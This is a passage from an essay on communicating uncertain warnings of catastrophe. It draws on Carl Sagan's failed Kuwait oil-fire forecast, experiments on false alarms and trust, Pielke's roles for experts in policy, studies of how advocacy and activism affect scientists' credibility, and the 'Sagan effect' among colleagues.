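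A more practical objection is length. The balanced vaccine message was 542 words and the original was 289, while Schneider had only twenty seconds to speak. Some critics reject the rules' emphasis on disclosure altogether. Osman and colleagues, whom van der Bles quotes, argued that the drive for openness about scientific uncertainty "specifically does more harm than good". The experiments on vague hedges support part of this claim, but those on ranges do not support a claim that broad.

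### One warning in three versions

The volcanologist's best estimate is still one in ten. She could put her warning in any of these ways:

- **Bare:** "An eruption could bury this town within the year. Pack a bag and learn your way out."
- **Vaguely hedged:** "An eruption could bury this town within the year, although there is a lot of uncertainty about that. Pack a bag and learn your way out."
- **Numerically bounded:** "There is about a one in ten chance that an eruption will bury this town within the year. It could be as low as one in fifteen or as high as one in five. Pack a bag and learn your way out."

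Nobody has tested these sentences, so any prediction has to rely on experiments about other subjects. She would probably lose little trust at first by giving the bare warning, except among people who already doubt that the volcano is dangerous. It might also persuade the most residents to pack, just as the one-sided text drew the most support for the power plant. But each resident would have to guess what "could" means, and she would lose more trust if she later had to revise her assessment.

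The hedged warning looks worst. A scientist who adds a hedge out of conscientiousness would lower trust in the information, and perhaps in herself, without telling her audience how large the chance is.

The bounded warning should reduce trust in her very little, and may increase it among sceptical residents. Fewer people might pack than after the bare version, because the range would correct those who had taken "could" to mean an even chance. She also needs grounds for both ends of the range. If her few instruments cannot rule out a much higher chance, she should say that she can't give an upper limit, because inventing one would repeat Sagan's mistake with his −25 °C. Howe's results suggest that this admission will lose her some of the trust the range would have gained.

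If a scientist's estimated range is sound, people need not wait for her to become more certain before they act. A town that had decided to evacuate at a 5% risk would leave if she estimated the risk at between about 7% and 20%, because the whole range is above its threshold.

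## What a warning costs when it does not come true

On 22 January 1991, during the Gulf War, Carl Sagan appeared on the American television programme *Nightline* to discuss the oil wells that Iraq had threatened to set on fire in occupied Kuwait. The first fires had just started. Zimmer (1992) reported that Sagan expected effects much like those of Tambora, an Indonesian volcano whose eruption in 1815 ruined harvests in North America and western Europe the following year. Sagan said this "seems to be in the cards" for South Asia, and perhaps for a significant fraction of the Northern Hemisphere. By the end of the year, his forecast had proved wrong.

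### From the oil wells to the monsoon

The forecast used physics from nuclear winter research, including the idea that sunlight warms dark smoke and makes it rise. Richard Turco, of the TTAPS group, scaled down his nuclear winter figures for the fires, which would make less than 1% as much smoke as a full nuclear war. He found that a significant amount might still reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. Rain would eventually wash it out, but by some early estimates the fires would burn for as long as three years, and new smoke would keep replacing the old.

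The main worry was the Asian monsoon. Every summer the Tibetan plateau heats up and the air above it rises. Moist air from the ocean moves in to replace it and drops rain on farms from India to Thailand. If the smoke cooled the plateau by even a couple of degrees, the air might not rise and the rains might fail, leaving hundreds of millions of people with nothing to harvest.

Each step was plausible, but the disaster needed all five. The fires had to make enough soot, and the soot had to be black enough to rise, get high enough to spread, stay up, and cool Tibet enough to stop the rains. If each step had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the disaster would have had only a 17% chance.

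Most other forecasters expected much less. Michael MacCracken's group at the Livermore weapons laboratory thought the worst plausible fires would make a cloud comparable to a bad day at Los Angeles airport, according to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a news item in *Science*. Richard Small, at a Californian consulting firm, predicted that most of the smoke would rise only about 3 km. Two computer simulations appeared in *Nature* that spring. *Environmental effects from burning oil wells in Kuwait* (Browning, Allam and Ballard, 1991) predicted a daytime drop of about 10 °C within 200 km of the fires and no change in the monsoon beyond its normal variation. *Climate response to smoke from the burning oil wells in Kuwait* (Bakan and colleagues, 1991) found 4 °C of cooling in the Gulf region and no weakening of the monsoon.

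Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to 610 wells and other oil installations. In May and June two research aircraft flew through the smoke. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, 1992) reported that the smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sun's radiation in parts of the Gulf, but that its effects outside the region were probably small. The fires gave off about a twentieth of the soot that some worst-case predictions had assumed. The smoke was paler than expected, partly because salt from the wells turned some plumes white. It rose no higher than about 6 km, well below the stratosphere, which begins at about 13 km there. Its particles attracted water, so clouds and rain probably removed them within days.

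The monsoon came, and one simulation by Thomas Sullivan, also at Livermore, suggested that the smoke might have increased rainfall in parts of India. Zimmer concluded that everyone had been wrong in one way or another, and some of the errors understated the danger. In April the US Environmental Protection Agency had described the toxins in the smoke as "not at levels of concern". In August public health experts at a Harvard conference estimated that the pollution would kill 1,000 Kuwaitis over the following year.

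### One prediction sticks

Turco blamed some of the confusion on television. He told Zimmer that scientists do the best they can with a sound bite, but the contingencies get left out and "you get saddled with one prediction, and it's hard to back out". In the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops*, published in February, he had said that there would be little effect if crews put the fires out within weeks, but that he expected darkness, cold and poor harvests in the region if the smoke lasted for months. The smoke lasted for months, and darkness and cold came to the Gulf. This conditional, regional forecast held up far better than the comparison with Tambora.

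Sagan was also more careful in print. In *A Weapon Beyond Control* (1991), an article for the Los Angeles Times eight days after *Nightline*, he wrote that "we cannot be certain" of the cooling. He explained that Tambora had put a very large quantity of transparent particles into the stratosphere, whereas the fires would put much less, but darker, material at a lower height, so the two cases were alike only in how much sunlight would get through. Even so, he thought the danger to Asia's food "likely enough that it should affect the war plans" of the countries involved. Limited time on television was therefore only part of the problem, because he still rated the danger higher than most of his colleagues did when he had a whole article to explain it.

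Sagan was criticized after the correction. *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday*, a 1992 article in the Dallas Morning News, said that he had "got burned" by the fires but that the result did not refute nuclear winter. Fred Singer, who had debated Sagan on *Nightline*, was harsher. In an account published by the Independent Institute, he wrote that the Kuwait smoke rained out after a few days and called the nuclear winter hypothesis "politics disguised as science".

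The Kuwait oil fires gave some evidence against the nuclear winter calculations. Hobbs and Radke measured soot equal to 1.6 and 2.8% of the fuel from two burning pools of oil, while the latest calculations assumed 3 to 10% for burning petroleum. This is a reason to lower only that number in the theory. The oil fires were too cool to push smoke through the stable layers of air above the Gulf, so they could not show what smoke from a burning city would do.

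Sagan later included his warning about the Kuwait oil fires in a list of his own mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World*. He wrote that the smoke had made noon pitch black and cooled the Gulf by 4 to 6 °C, but that Asia was spared. He acknowledged, "I did not sufficiently stress the uncertainty of the calculations."

### Why nothing happens after most good warnings

A failed forecast does not prove that the warning was a mistake. What forecasters call the cost-loss rule is a simpler form of the warning threshold from the discussion of inductive risk. Under this rule, a precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* is worth taking when the probability *p* of that loss is greater than *C*/*L*.

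In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) based an experiment on this rule. Students at the University of Washington played managers who had to decide each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of frost was 20% or more. A computer gave advice based on real forecasts for 60 nights, 18 of which were freezing. The chance of frost at which it advised salting differed between groups. The table shows what would have happened to a manager who always followed the advice. The last two columns are calculated from LeClerc's counts.

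| Advice to salt when the chance of frost reaches | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest advice gave a false alarm nearly two times out of three. The advice with the fewest false alarms cost the most, because it gave no warning on 11 freezing nights.

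The rarer and worse the event, the larger the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms. If losing a town would be 50 times as bad as evacuating it, the town should evacuate at a 2% risk, and an accurate volcanologist who orders evacuations at 2% will see nothing happen 49 times out of 50. For a danger to the whole world, *L* is so large that a much smaller probability could justify a costly precaution, if the precaution works. If it would remove only a tenth of the risk, the probability needed to justify it is ten times higher.

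Sagan used similar reasoning in his article, citing the military principle that planners should consider even unlikely events if the consequences are serious enough. He was asking Iraq not to burn the wells and the allies not to bomb large numbers of oil facilities. A chance of a few per cent would have supported that advice, because the food of hundreds of millions of people was at stake. He could have warned of "a small chance of famine across South Asia", made the same requests, and had much less to retract.

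### How much trust should a miss cost?

Warnings of rare disasters usually don't come true, whether the warner is good or bad, so an audience needs some other way to tell the two apart. How much the audience can learn from a miss depends heavily on how the warning was worded.

Suppose a listener thinks a speaker is 50% likely to be reliable, and the speaker says that a disaster *will* happen. Reliable speakers who say this are right 95% of the time, and alarmists are right 10% of the time. If the disaster doesn't happen, the listener should lower the probability that the speaker is reliable to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%, because reliable speakers are wrong 5% of the time and alarmists are wrong 90% of the time.

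A second speaker, whom the listener also considers 50% likely to be reliable, says that there is "a 10% chance" of the disaster. The event follows 10% of such warnings from reliable speakers and 1% of those from careless ones. After one miss, the listener's trust in the speaker is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. Trust would fall below 5% only after 31 misses in a row.

If the disaster came, trust in the first speaker would rise to 90% and trust in the second to 91%. A flat prediction therefore risks nearly all of a speaker's credibility and gains no more trust than the honest percentage does.

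A drawback of this protection is that it also covers careless speakers. Someone who says "10%" about dangers that really have a 1% chance also keeps nearly all of his audience's trust after a miss, because a miss is such weak evidence about who is right. The protection also disappears if the audience never hears the percentage. Anyone who heard only the comparison with Tambora had good reason to judge Sagan as the first kind of speaker.

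### What people do after false alarms

Real people may not reason this way. Most of the evidence about them comes from weather warnings, which people receive often enough for researchers to count how many turn out to be wrong. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

The most worrying result comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared the casualties of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 with the share of earlier warnings in each area that had been false. Where this share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and injuries 14 to 32% higher, other things being equal. Deaths are a better measure than survey answers about what people would do, though areas with many false alarms may differ in ways that the study did not capture.

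Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern states. The actual share of false alarms in a county predicted neither how many false alarms residents thought there were nor whether they took shelter. Residents who believed that false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say that they had protected themselves. But the false alarm share varied little in these surveys. It averaged almost 90%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier national survey in which the actual share did predict people's behaviour, although it did not predict their impressions. People might respond a little less after many false alarms without being aware that they had kept track of them.

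Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often. American forecasters have done this, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they have missed more tornadoes and given people less time to take cover as a result. Simmons sees merit in the change. But he and Sutter had found in an earlier paper that false alarms and short notice affect casualties about equally, so the weather service could not save lives by reducing one at the expense of the other.

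The salting experiment tested the same remedy. Students tended to trust the advice more when there were fewer false alarms, but raising the threshold from 20 to 30% made no significant difference to trust, obedience or the quality of decisions. Telling people the chance of frost worked better. At the 20% threshold, students who saw the probability beside the advice followed it more, made better decisions and trusted it slightly more. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), reports that very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions.

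The 354 students whose results LeClerc analysed were playing for a few dollars, with no danger to their homes. An earlier experiment in the same series also found a drawback to giving people probabilities. When the chance of frost was about 17 to 23%, just high enough to make salting worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature. A low probability can protect a speaker's credibility and still leave the audience unprotected, so it needs to come with a recommendation.

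Explaining a false alarm afterwards also seems to help. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness from the agencies that issue warnings can reduce scepticism, though it also reports that warnings become less effective at getting people to act in advance when a hazard has many false alarms. LeClerc cites a study of hurricanes in which most people who had evacuated for nothing would do so again. By contrast, Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes residents of the town of Carnation who have stopped responding to an evacuation alarm that kept sounding falsely. The mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that nobody else has come.

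### Forecasts with a date

People can see that tornado warnings are sometimes right. But nobody would be left to see a forecast of the end of the world come true, so, as Rode and Fischbeck (2021) wrote in *Apocalypse now?*, such forecasts "are observed only in their failure".

*The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) examines 79 predictions of a climate-caused apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970. According to a summary from the researchers' university, the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020 without the predicted event, and 43% of the 79 included no uncertainty about the date. The 11 predictions from before 2000 put the apocalypse an average of 22 years away, and the 68 later ones put it an average of 21 years away. Paul Ehrlich, who led the biologists' paper on nuclear winter, had described some of his forecasts of environmental collapse as nearly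 certain.

Some of the warnings counted as failures may not be clear failures. Prince Charles repeatedly warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did not act by a certain date. The collapse could still come after such a deadline passes, since the damage could take decades to appear. But he then announced a new deadline, and people who have heard several final deadlines have reason to doubt the next one.

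In the collection, scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, compared with less than half for other people. But forecasts that mentioned uncertainty appeared in fewer online search results. So the public mostly sees the most confident forecasts, and scientists may share the blame when those forecasts fail.

Rode and Fischbeck advise scientists to also make smaller, shorter-term predictions, so that people can learn how accurate they are. The volcanologist could publish a forecast of earth tremors every month. Suppose that reliable forecasters are right about tremors 80% of the time and careless ones are right 50% of the time. If eight of her first ten forecasts are correct, a listener who was initially 50% confident that she is reliable should now be about 87% confident. Skill at predicting tremors may not carry over fully to eruptions, but her record on tremors is far better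 evidence of her reliability than another year without an eruption.

### Warnings that people heed

A warning can also look false because it worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production and later to end it, and the worst of the damage never happened. Zimmer notes that 1970s simulations of ozone loss were wildly inaccurate, although the basic principle was right. Someone who remembers the warning but not the treaty could easily think it was a false alarm.

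The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Companies and governments spent years repairing their software, little went wrong when the date changed, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated. Some countries that prepared much less also had few failures. That suggests some of the effort was unnecessary, though those countries also used software that its makers had already repaired.

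In the trust calculation, a warning that people heed should not lower their trust in the speaker. If the precaution removes the danger completely, nothing happens whether the speaker was reliable or an alarmist, so the listener's trust should stay at 50%. A listener who forgets about the precaution will treat the quiet outcome as a miss and cut trust in the first speaker to 5%. Evacuations and road salt cause less of this confusion than treaties and repairs, which prevent the event itself, because the volcano still erupts and the temperature still falls below freezing.

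Speakers can reduce the confusion by saying in advance what will happen if nobody acts, and by recording evidence of the danger before it disappears. Programmers, for example, could set the clock forward on an unrepaired machine and record what failed. Without such evidence, any alarmist can claim that the warning prevented a disaster.

Sagan could not have made that claim about Kuwait. Firefighters worked much faster than expected and put out the last fire on 6 November, but the smoke was already staying below 6 km when Hobbs and Radke measured it in May and June, while about 4.6 million barrels of oil were burning every day.

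## Advocate or honest broker

Sagan made requests to governments when he warned about nuclear winter and the Kuwait oil wells. Some people think scientists should leave such requests to others, because an expert who takes sides is easier to distrust. Others think a scientist who sees a catastrophe coming and recommends nothing has failed the public.

### Pielke's four roles

*Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke's summary of his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, describes four roles that an expert can play. The appropriate role depends partly on the situation. Where people share the relevant values and the facts are fairly certain, evidence can settle what to do. The expert can then be a pure scientist, who does research and takes no part in the decision, or a science arbiter, who answers the factual questions that decision-makers ask.

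Evidence cannot settle the matter when values clash and uncertainty is high. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans* explains that Pielke then sees two possible roles, the issue advocate, who tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option, and the honest broker, who tries to clarify or widen it. The volcanologist could play any of the four roles.

| Role | What the expert does | What the volcanologist might do |
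|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research and stays out of the decision | Publish a paper on how magma rises |
| Science arbiter | Answers decision-makers' factual questions | Tell the town council, when it asks, that the chance of an eruption this year is one in ten |
| Issue advocate | Argues for fewer options, often just one | Urge the council to evacuate now |
| Honest broker | Sets out the options and their consequences | Compare leaving now, leaving when tremors reach a set level, and staying with an escape plan |

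Pielke uses two imaginary meetings to show how much the situation matters. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how science and politics interact, retold them in her review of the book for American Scientist (2008). In one, about fifty people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so they mainly need to know when and where it will strike. In the other, the same people must decide whether to allow abortion in their community, and more information will not make them agree.

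Warnings of a global catastrophe usually resemble both meetings. Nobody wanted a nuclear winter, but in 1983 people disagreed about whether having fewer weapons would make war more or less likely, and about how far to trust the Soviet Union. Because everyone wants to survive, the science alone can seem to determine the right policy.

Pielke considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he criticizes the "stealth issue advocate", who argues for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. *The Honest Broker versus the Epistocrat* (Post and Bienzeisler, 2024) describes the harm that he and other theorists expect from this. If a scientist claims that the evidence proves a policy right, people who dislike the policy can't argue about priorities, so they attack the evidence. The dispute then shifts from values, which anyone can debate, to data that few people can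 judge.

### Where Sagan fits

In *Foreign Affairs*, a policy journal, Sagan was an open issue advocate who argued for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. But his chart was harder for readers to dispute than his recommendation. Its "Doomsday Threshold" made the choice of how many warheads to keep look like a matter of physics alone, when it also depended on how much people valued deterrence.

The Washington conference of October 1983 came closer to stealth advocacy, because the organisers tried to keep policy out of it and Sagan published his case for deep cuts that same winter. A science arbiter might also keep policy out of a scientific meeting, so that alone does not show that anyone was hiding anything. Still, the audience could have judged the speakers better if each had said what policy he or she favoured.

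Governments later used the same findings to defend very different policies, which supports Pielke's view that science rarely determines policy when people disagree about values.

An honest broker in 1983 could have compared deep cuts in nuclear arsenals, a missile shield, aiming weapons away from cities and storing food, and estimated how much harm would remain under each. A fair comparison can still find some options better than others. A broker who accepted Sagan's argument that the shield would not prevent nuclear winter would have had to say so.

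### Objections to the broker

A broker still has to choose which options to show. If the volcanologist gives the council three plans, she has in effect ruled out a fourth, such as moving the town permanently. Pielke likens the broker to a travel website, which shows customers their options and lets them decide, but the people who run such a site choose which flights appear first. A broker's audience may never notice what she left out, though it would at least know which plan an advocate favored.

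Jasanoff objected that the line between the two meetings moves as people learn more. Burning coal was once a matter of taste and convenience, but climate research has led many people to think governments should restrict it. She also denied that more options are always better. In 1984 a British commission on embryo research, led by Mary Warnock, recommended allowing regulated experiments on embryos only up to 14 days old. The limit narrowed the options, and many people credit it with calming a bitter dispute.

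The Warnock limit is a good argument for letting experts narrow the options, but it does little to justify Sagan's threshold. A public commission negotiated the 14-day limit and could present it as a compromise. Sagan based his threshold on his own reading of his group's calculations and presented it as a discovery.

Pielke had also criticised climate scientists for embracing the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, when their findings could have supported many other policies. Jasanoff replied that a treaty keeps countries talking, so a scientist could reasonably support it without thinking its first terms were the best ones. She wanted experts to be honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives, who disclose the limits of what they know, because values already influence how scientists collect and interpret information, as the argument about inductive risk also implies.

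Another objection is that one person can rarely be an honest broker, and Pielke agrees. Nobody knows everything relevant to a policy, and everyone has biases, so he thinks committees with official standing do the job best. But they can fail too. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he has accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of stealth advocacy for sneaking assumptions into its analysis. Committees are also slow, so if the volcanologist sees signs that the mountain will erupt tonight, she should tell people to leave. Pielke accepts that an expert should play a very different role when a tornado is approaching.

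### The case for speaking out

Silence also has effects. If the volcanologist publishes her paper and tells nobody in the town, the residents will carry on as before, which is one of the options the council could have chosen. This is a strong objection to the pure scientist's role in an emergency. It is a weaker objection to the honest broker's role, because the honest broker does speak. Even so, a calm list of options may leave people thinking that none of them is urgent.

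Schneider thought that a scientist could be an advocate without betraying science, provided that he was open about his values. In a January 2014 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, Michael Mann recalled that Schneider used to say "scientist-advocate" was not an oxymoron, and that scientists need not give up their citizenship at the door of a public meeting. Mann borrowed the Department of Homeland Security's slogan, "If you see something, say something", and asked how he would explain to his grandchildren that he had seen the threat and not spoken up in time.

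Schneider was an open issue advocate by Pielke's definition, and the two disagree less than their followers might expect. Pielke tells his students that he doesn't mind which role they choose as long as they don't hide it. In practice, the dispute has been over who is being open about their role. *More on Real Climate as Honest Broker*, a post on Prometheus, a blog where Pielke wrote, complained that RealClimate's scientists seemed to confuse the roles of advocate and broker.

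Mann's readers disagreed with one another too. One argued that a scientist speaks as an expert about the climate but only as a citizen about policy, since judging a policy also takes knowledge of economics, law and trade. Another replied that "stop" is not a particular policy. A third warned that public advocacy leads scientists to choose different research topics, keep company with people who agree with them, and pursue contrary hypotheses less vigorously. This may be the most serious worry about advocacy. Opinion researchers can measure whether an audience trusts an advocate, but not whether the advocate has stopped looking for mistakes.

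Other scientists think Mann asked for too little. Wyatt, Gardner and Thierry (2024), in *Actions speak louder than words*, agree that scientists must speak out but want them to join social movements as well, because conventional scientific work has not brought change quickly enough.

### What advocacy does to credibility

Many scientists avoid advocacy because they expect it to make the public stop trusting them. In 2014 John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested this. A member of the team writes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that they showed American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The posts represented six levels of advocacy, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*.

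Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson lost credibility with the 1,235 participants only when he called for new nuclear power plants. He lost none when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or made one other specific recommendation. James Hansen has made a similar call for nuclear power in real life, and 4S uses him as an example of an issue advocate.

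Kotcher's team concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate. But if the study's six groups were equal in size, each had only about 206 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a credibility loss of *d* = 0.28, so the study could easily have missed smaller losses. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the study but did not want scientists to take it as a "green light" to say anything at all.

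Which policy a scientist recommends seems to matter more than whether they recommend one. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) cites a second experiment, in which a climate scientist gained credibility by writing opinion articles that suggested education campaigns, but not when the scientist recommended regulations.

Endorsing a politician can reduce trust far more. In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half saw a summary of the endorsement, and the rest read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as an informed source by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality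 by 0.63.

When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, 37% of the Trump supporters in the control group asked for one from *Nature*, and the endorsement cut that share by 14 percentage points. It also slightly lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general (by 0.13 and 0.16), including those in other fields who had no say in the endorsement. Biden supporters gained little trust, and hardly anyone changed their opinion of the candidates.

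### Does it help to sound like a broker?

Post and Bienzeisler tested whether scientists keep more trust when they separate evidence from politics. They studied three German disputes, over closing schools during the pandemic, banning domestic flights and shooting wolves in residential areas. For each dispute, about 2,000 people read a news item about a scientist who presented a finding and drew a policy conclusion from it. In one version he said that politicians must now listen to the science. In the other he said that he saw good reasons for the policy, but that society should openly discuss how to weigh them against other concerns.

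The second style raised trust slightly overall in five of the six cases, though one of those gains was only borderline. Most of the gain came from people who opposed the scientist's advice. Among strong opponents of flight restrictions, for example, trust in a scientist who favoured a ban was about half a standard deviation higher when he invited debate. People who supported the advice usually trusted the scientist equally either way, although the one who wanted schools open lost a little trust among people who agreed with him.

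Post and Bienzeisler call this second scientist an honest broker, but he does not fit Pielke's definition very well. He presents and supports only one policy, while admitting that other people may weigh things differently. That makes him closer to the open advocate whom Schneider defended. The experiment is good evidence that scientists should not claim that science dictates a policy, but it gives them little reason to keep their recommendations to themselves. The researchers did not measure whether readers came to support the policy, so the modest style may have been less persuasive.

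### Scientists who protest

Two recent studies of activism by scientists seem to contradict each other. In one, *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025), 2,856 Americans read a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or joined it, and in others no scientist appeared. Readers trusted the scientist who joined no less than the one who only endorsed, and neither action lowered trust in environmental scientists generally. But neither action turned readers against drilling, increased support for the protesters or raised donations to climate groups.

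Thürmer and colleagues found that activism can reduce scientists' credibility. In their first experiment, 491 Americans read profiles of two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and one who gave interviews and public lectures. They rated the activist slightly less competent (*d* = 0.15), but agreed with both about equally. In the second, with 636 people, the activist had been arrested while trying to block trains, and the other scientist taught classes and organised lectures. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated the credibility of the activist's findings 6.7 and the other scientist's 8.2. They also trusted the activist's field less (*d* = 0.25).

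The two studies differ largely in what they compared. Dablander and colleagues never showed people a scientist who stayed away from the protest, so they could not detect what a scientist loses by getting involved at all. Thürmer and colleagues did, but their descriptions may have exaggerated the loss. In their first experiment, the lecturer identified as "a neutral expert", while the activist saw no strong divide between research and activism, so readers may have been reacting to that blurring as much as to the rallies. Activism reduced people's trust but did not destroy it, since even the arrested scientist scored well above the middle of the scale.

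The losses in the second experiment were larger among people who trusted science less and people further to the political right, who are often the ones a climate campaign still has to persuade.

### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that much of the public is comfortable with scientists taking part in politics. Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, questioned 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. They found that 83% agreed that scientists should communicate about science with the public. Roughly half agreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies, while 23% disagreed. Another 21% disagreed that scientists should be more involved in making policy. About a quarter took no side on such questions. Support was lower among conservatives and people on the right.

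Such answers probably overstate people's tolerance of advocacy by scientists, because the questions do not name a policy. Someone who likes the idea may imagine scientists advocating something sensible. The Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment were reacting to a particular choice they disliked.

In the United States, party loyalty already affects how people respond to scientists. *Rebuilding GeoHealth* (2026) cites a January 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 89% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were confident that scientists act in the public interest. *There is not one public* (2026) adds that people are more willing to let scientists influence policy when they think scientists want to serve the public. This gives advocates a practical reason to explain their motives, in addition to Schneider's moral one.

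### Unfamiliar dangers and repeated appeals

Most of these experiments used subjects that people had heard about for years, such as climate change and COVID-19. None involved a scientist who demands drastic measures against an unfamiliar danger that other experts dispute, as Sagan did in 1983 and as some AI researchers do now. An audience without settled opinions might be more open to such a scientist, or might have only her manner to judge her by. Post and Bienzeisler found the weakest effects of style in the dispute over schools, which the media had covered heavily for a year. This may mean that how a scientist gives advice matters more while people are still making up their minds.

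The participants also encountered each scientist only once, usually in a few paragraphs about someone they had never heard of, whereas Sagan was famous and campaigned for years. Zhang did not know how long the loss of trust in *Nature* would last, but he asked people beforehand whether they expected the journal to have endorsed a candidate. Among Trump supporters, the loss was two to three times as large for those who thought an endorsement not at all likely as for those who were sure there had been one. A known advocate may therefore lose less trust with each new appeal, though perhaps only because the people who object to advocacy have already stopped trusting her.

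## How colleagues treat scientists who become famous

A scientist who speaks out risks her colleagues' respect as well as the public's trust. Colleagues decide whether she gets a job, a grant or a promotion, and many scientists believe that colleagues look down on researchers who become famous. Critics named this attitude the Sagan effect. Science Friday's *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the ‘Celebrity Scientist’* defines it as researchers' assumption that the more famous a scientist is, the worse their research must be. The term also refers to the harm this assumption does to careers.

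### Harvard and the National Academy of Sciences

The Sagan effect is named after two rejections of Carl Sagan. Harvard refused him tenure in 1968, and the National Academy of Sciences, the most prestigious scientific society in the United States, voted against admitting him in 1992. Science Friday attributes both to his fame. Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, also attribute both to the Sagan effect.

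The dates make this doubtful for Harvard. In 1968 Sagan gave popular public lectures, and some scientists already thought he promoted himself too much, but he was not yet a celebrity. His first major book for general readers came out in 1973, he began appearing regularly on the *Tonight Show* in about 1977, and *Cosmos* followed in 1980.

Morrison (2014), a former student of Sagan's, suggests other reasons in the memoir *Carl Sagan*. Sagan's outgoing manner and his interest in subjects outside traditional astronomy set him apart from the Harvard astronomers. Many astronomers of the time considered planetary research barely respectable and the study of life beyond Earth not respectable at all.

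The chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had known Sagan at the University of Chicago, wrote to Harvard's tenure committee and strongly advised against giving Sagan tenure. In another letter, Urey recalled that Sagan had visited his office with ideas about the origin of life on the planets, and that he was "not much interested". He preferred young scientists such as Stanley Miller, who did experiments "instead of talking about them". He thought no well-run journal would accept Sagan's paper on the Moon, but had a higher opinion of the one on Venus. Urey complained that Sagan speculated too much, a criticism that could also apply to a scientist who wasn't famous.

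Sagan's fame is a more likely cause of the Academy's decision to reject him, because by 1992 he was probably the best-known scientist in the world. According to Gizmodo, some members blocked his nomination in the first round, which forced a debate and a vote of the full membership. He needed two-thirds of the votes and got barely half. Two years later the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal, perhaps partly to make up for the rejection.

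But Sagan had also spent a decade campaigning on nuclear weapons. Morrison writes that the disputes over nuclear winter made him many enemies, and Smithsonian magazine reports that some scientists resented his use of fame for advocacy. His forecast about the Kuwait oil fires had failed the year before the vote. Nobody can tell from the result how much television, politics, that forecast or honest doubts about his research influenced the members' votes.

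If the National Academy of Sciences penalised scientists for fame or advocacy, the penalty did not keep all of them out. The Academy elected Paul Ehrlich in 1985, two years after he led the biologists' paper that raised the possibility of human extinction, and Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist and popular essayist, in 1989.

### Sagan's research record

In *The Measure of a Life*, published in *Skeptic*, the magazine's editor, Michael Shermer, tested the charge that Sagan was only a populariser. He counted 500 scientific papers in Sagan's 265-page curriculum vitae, 67 of them in *Science* or *Nature*. He had no figures for ordinary Academy members, so he compared Sagan with the eminent biologists Gould, Jared Diamond, Ernst Mayr and E. O. Wilson. Gould had 45 articles in the two journals, and Diamond had 21 apart from his regular column in *Nature*. Shermer concluded that Sagan stood "toe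 to toe" with all four.

The total of 500 probably includes conference abstracts, since Shermer left them out when he compared Sagan's overall output with that of the others. Morrison counts more than 300 papers, or about ten a year, which is still a lot.

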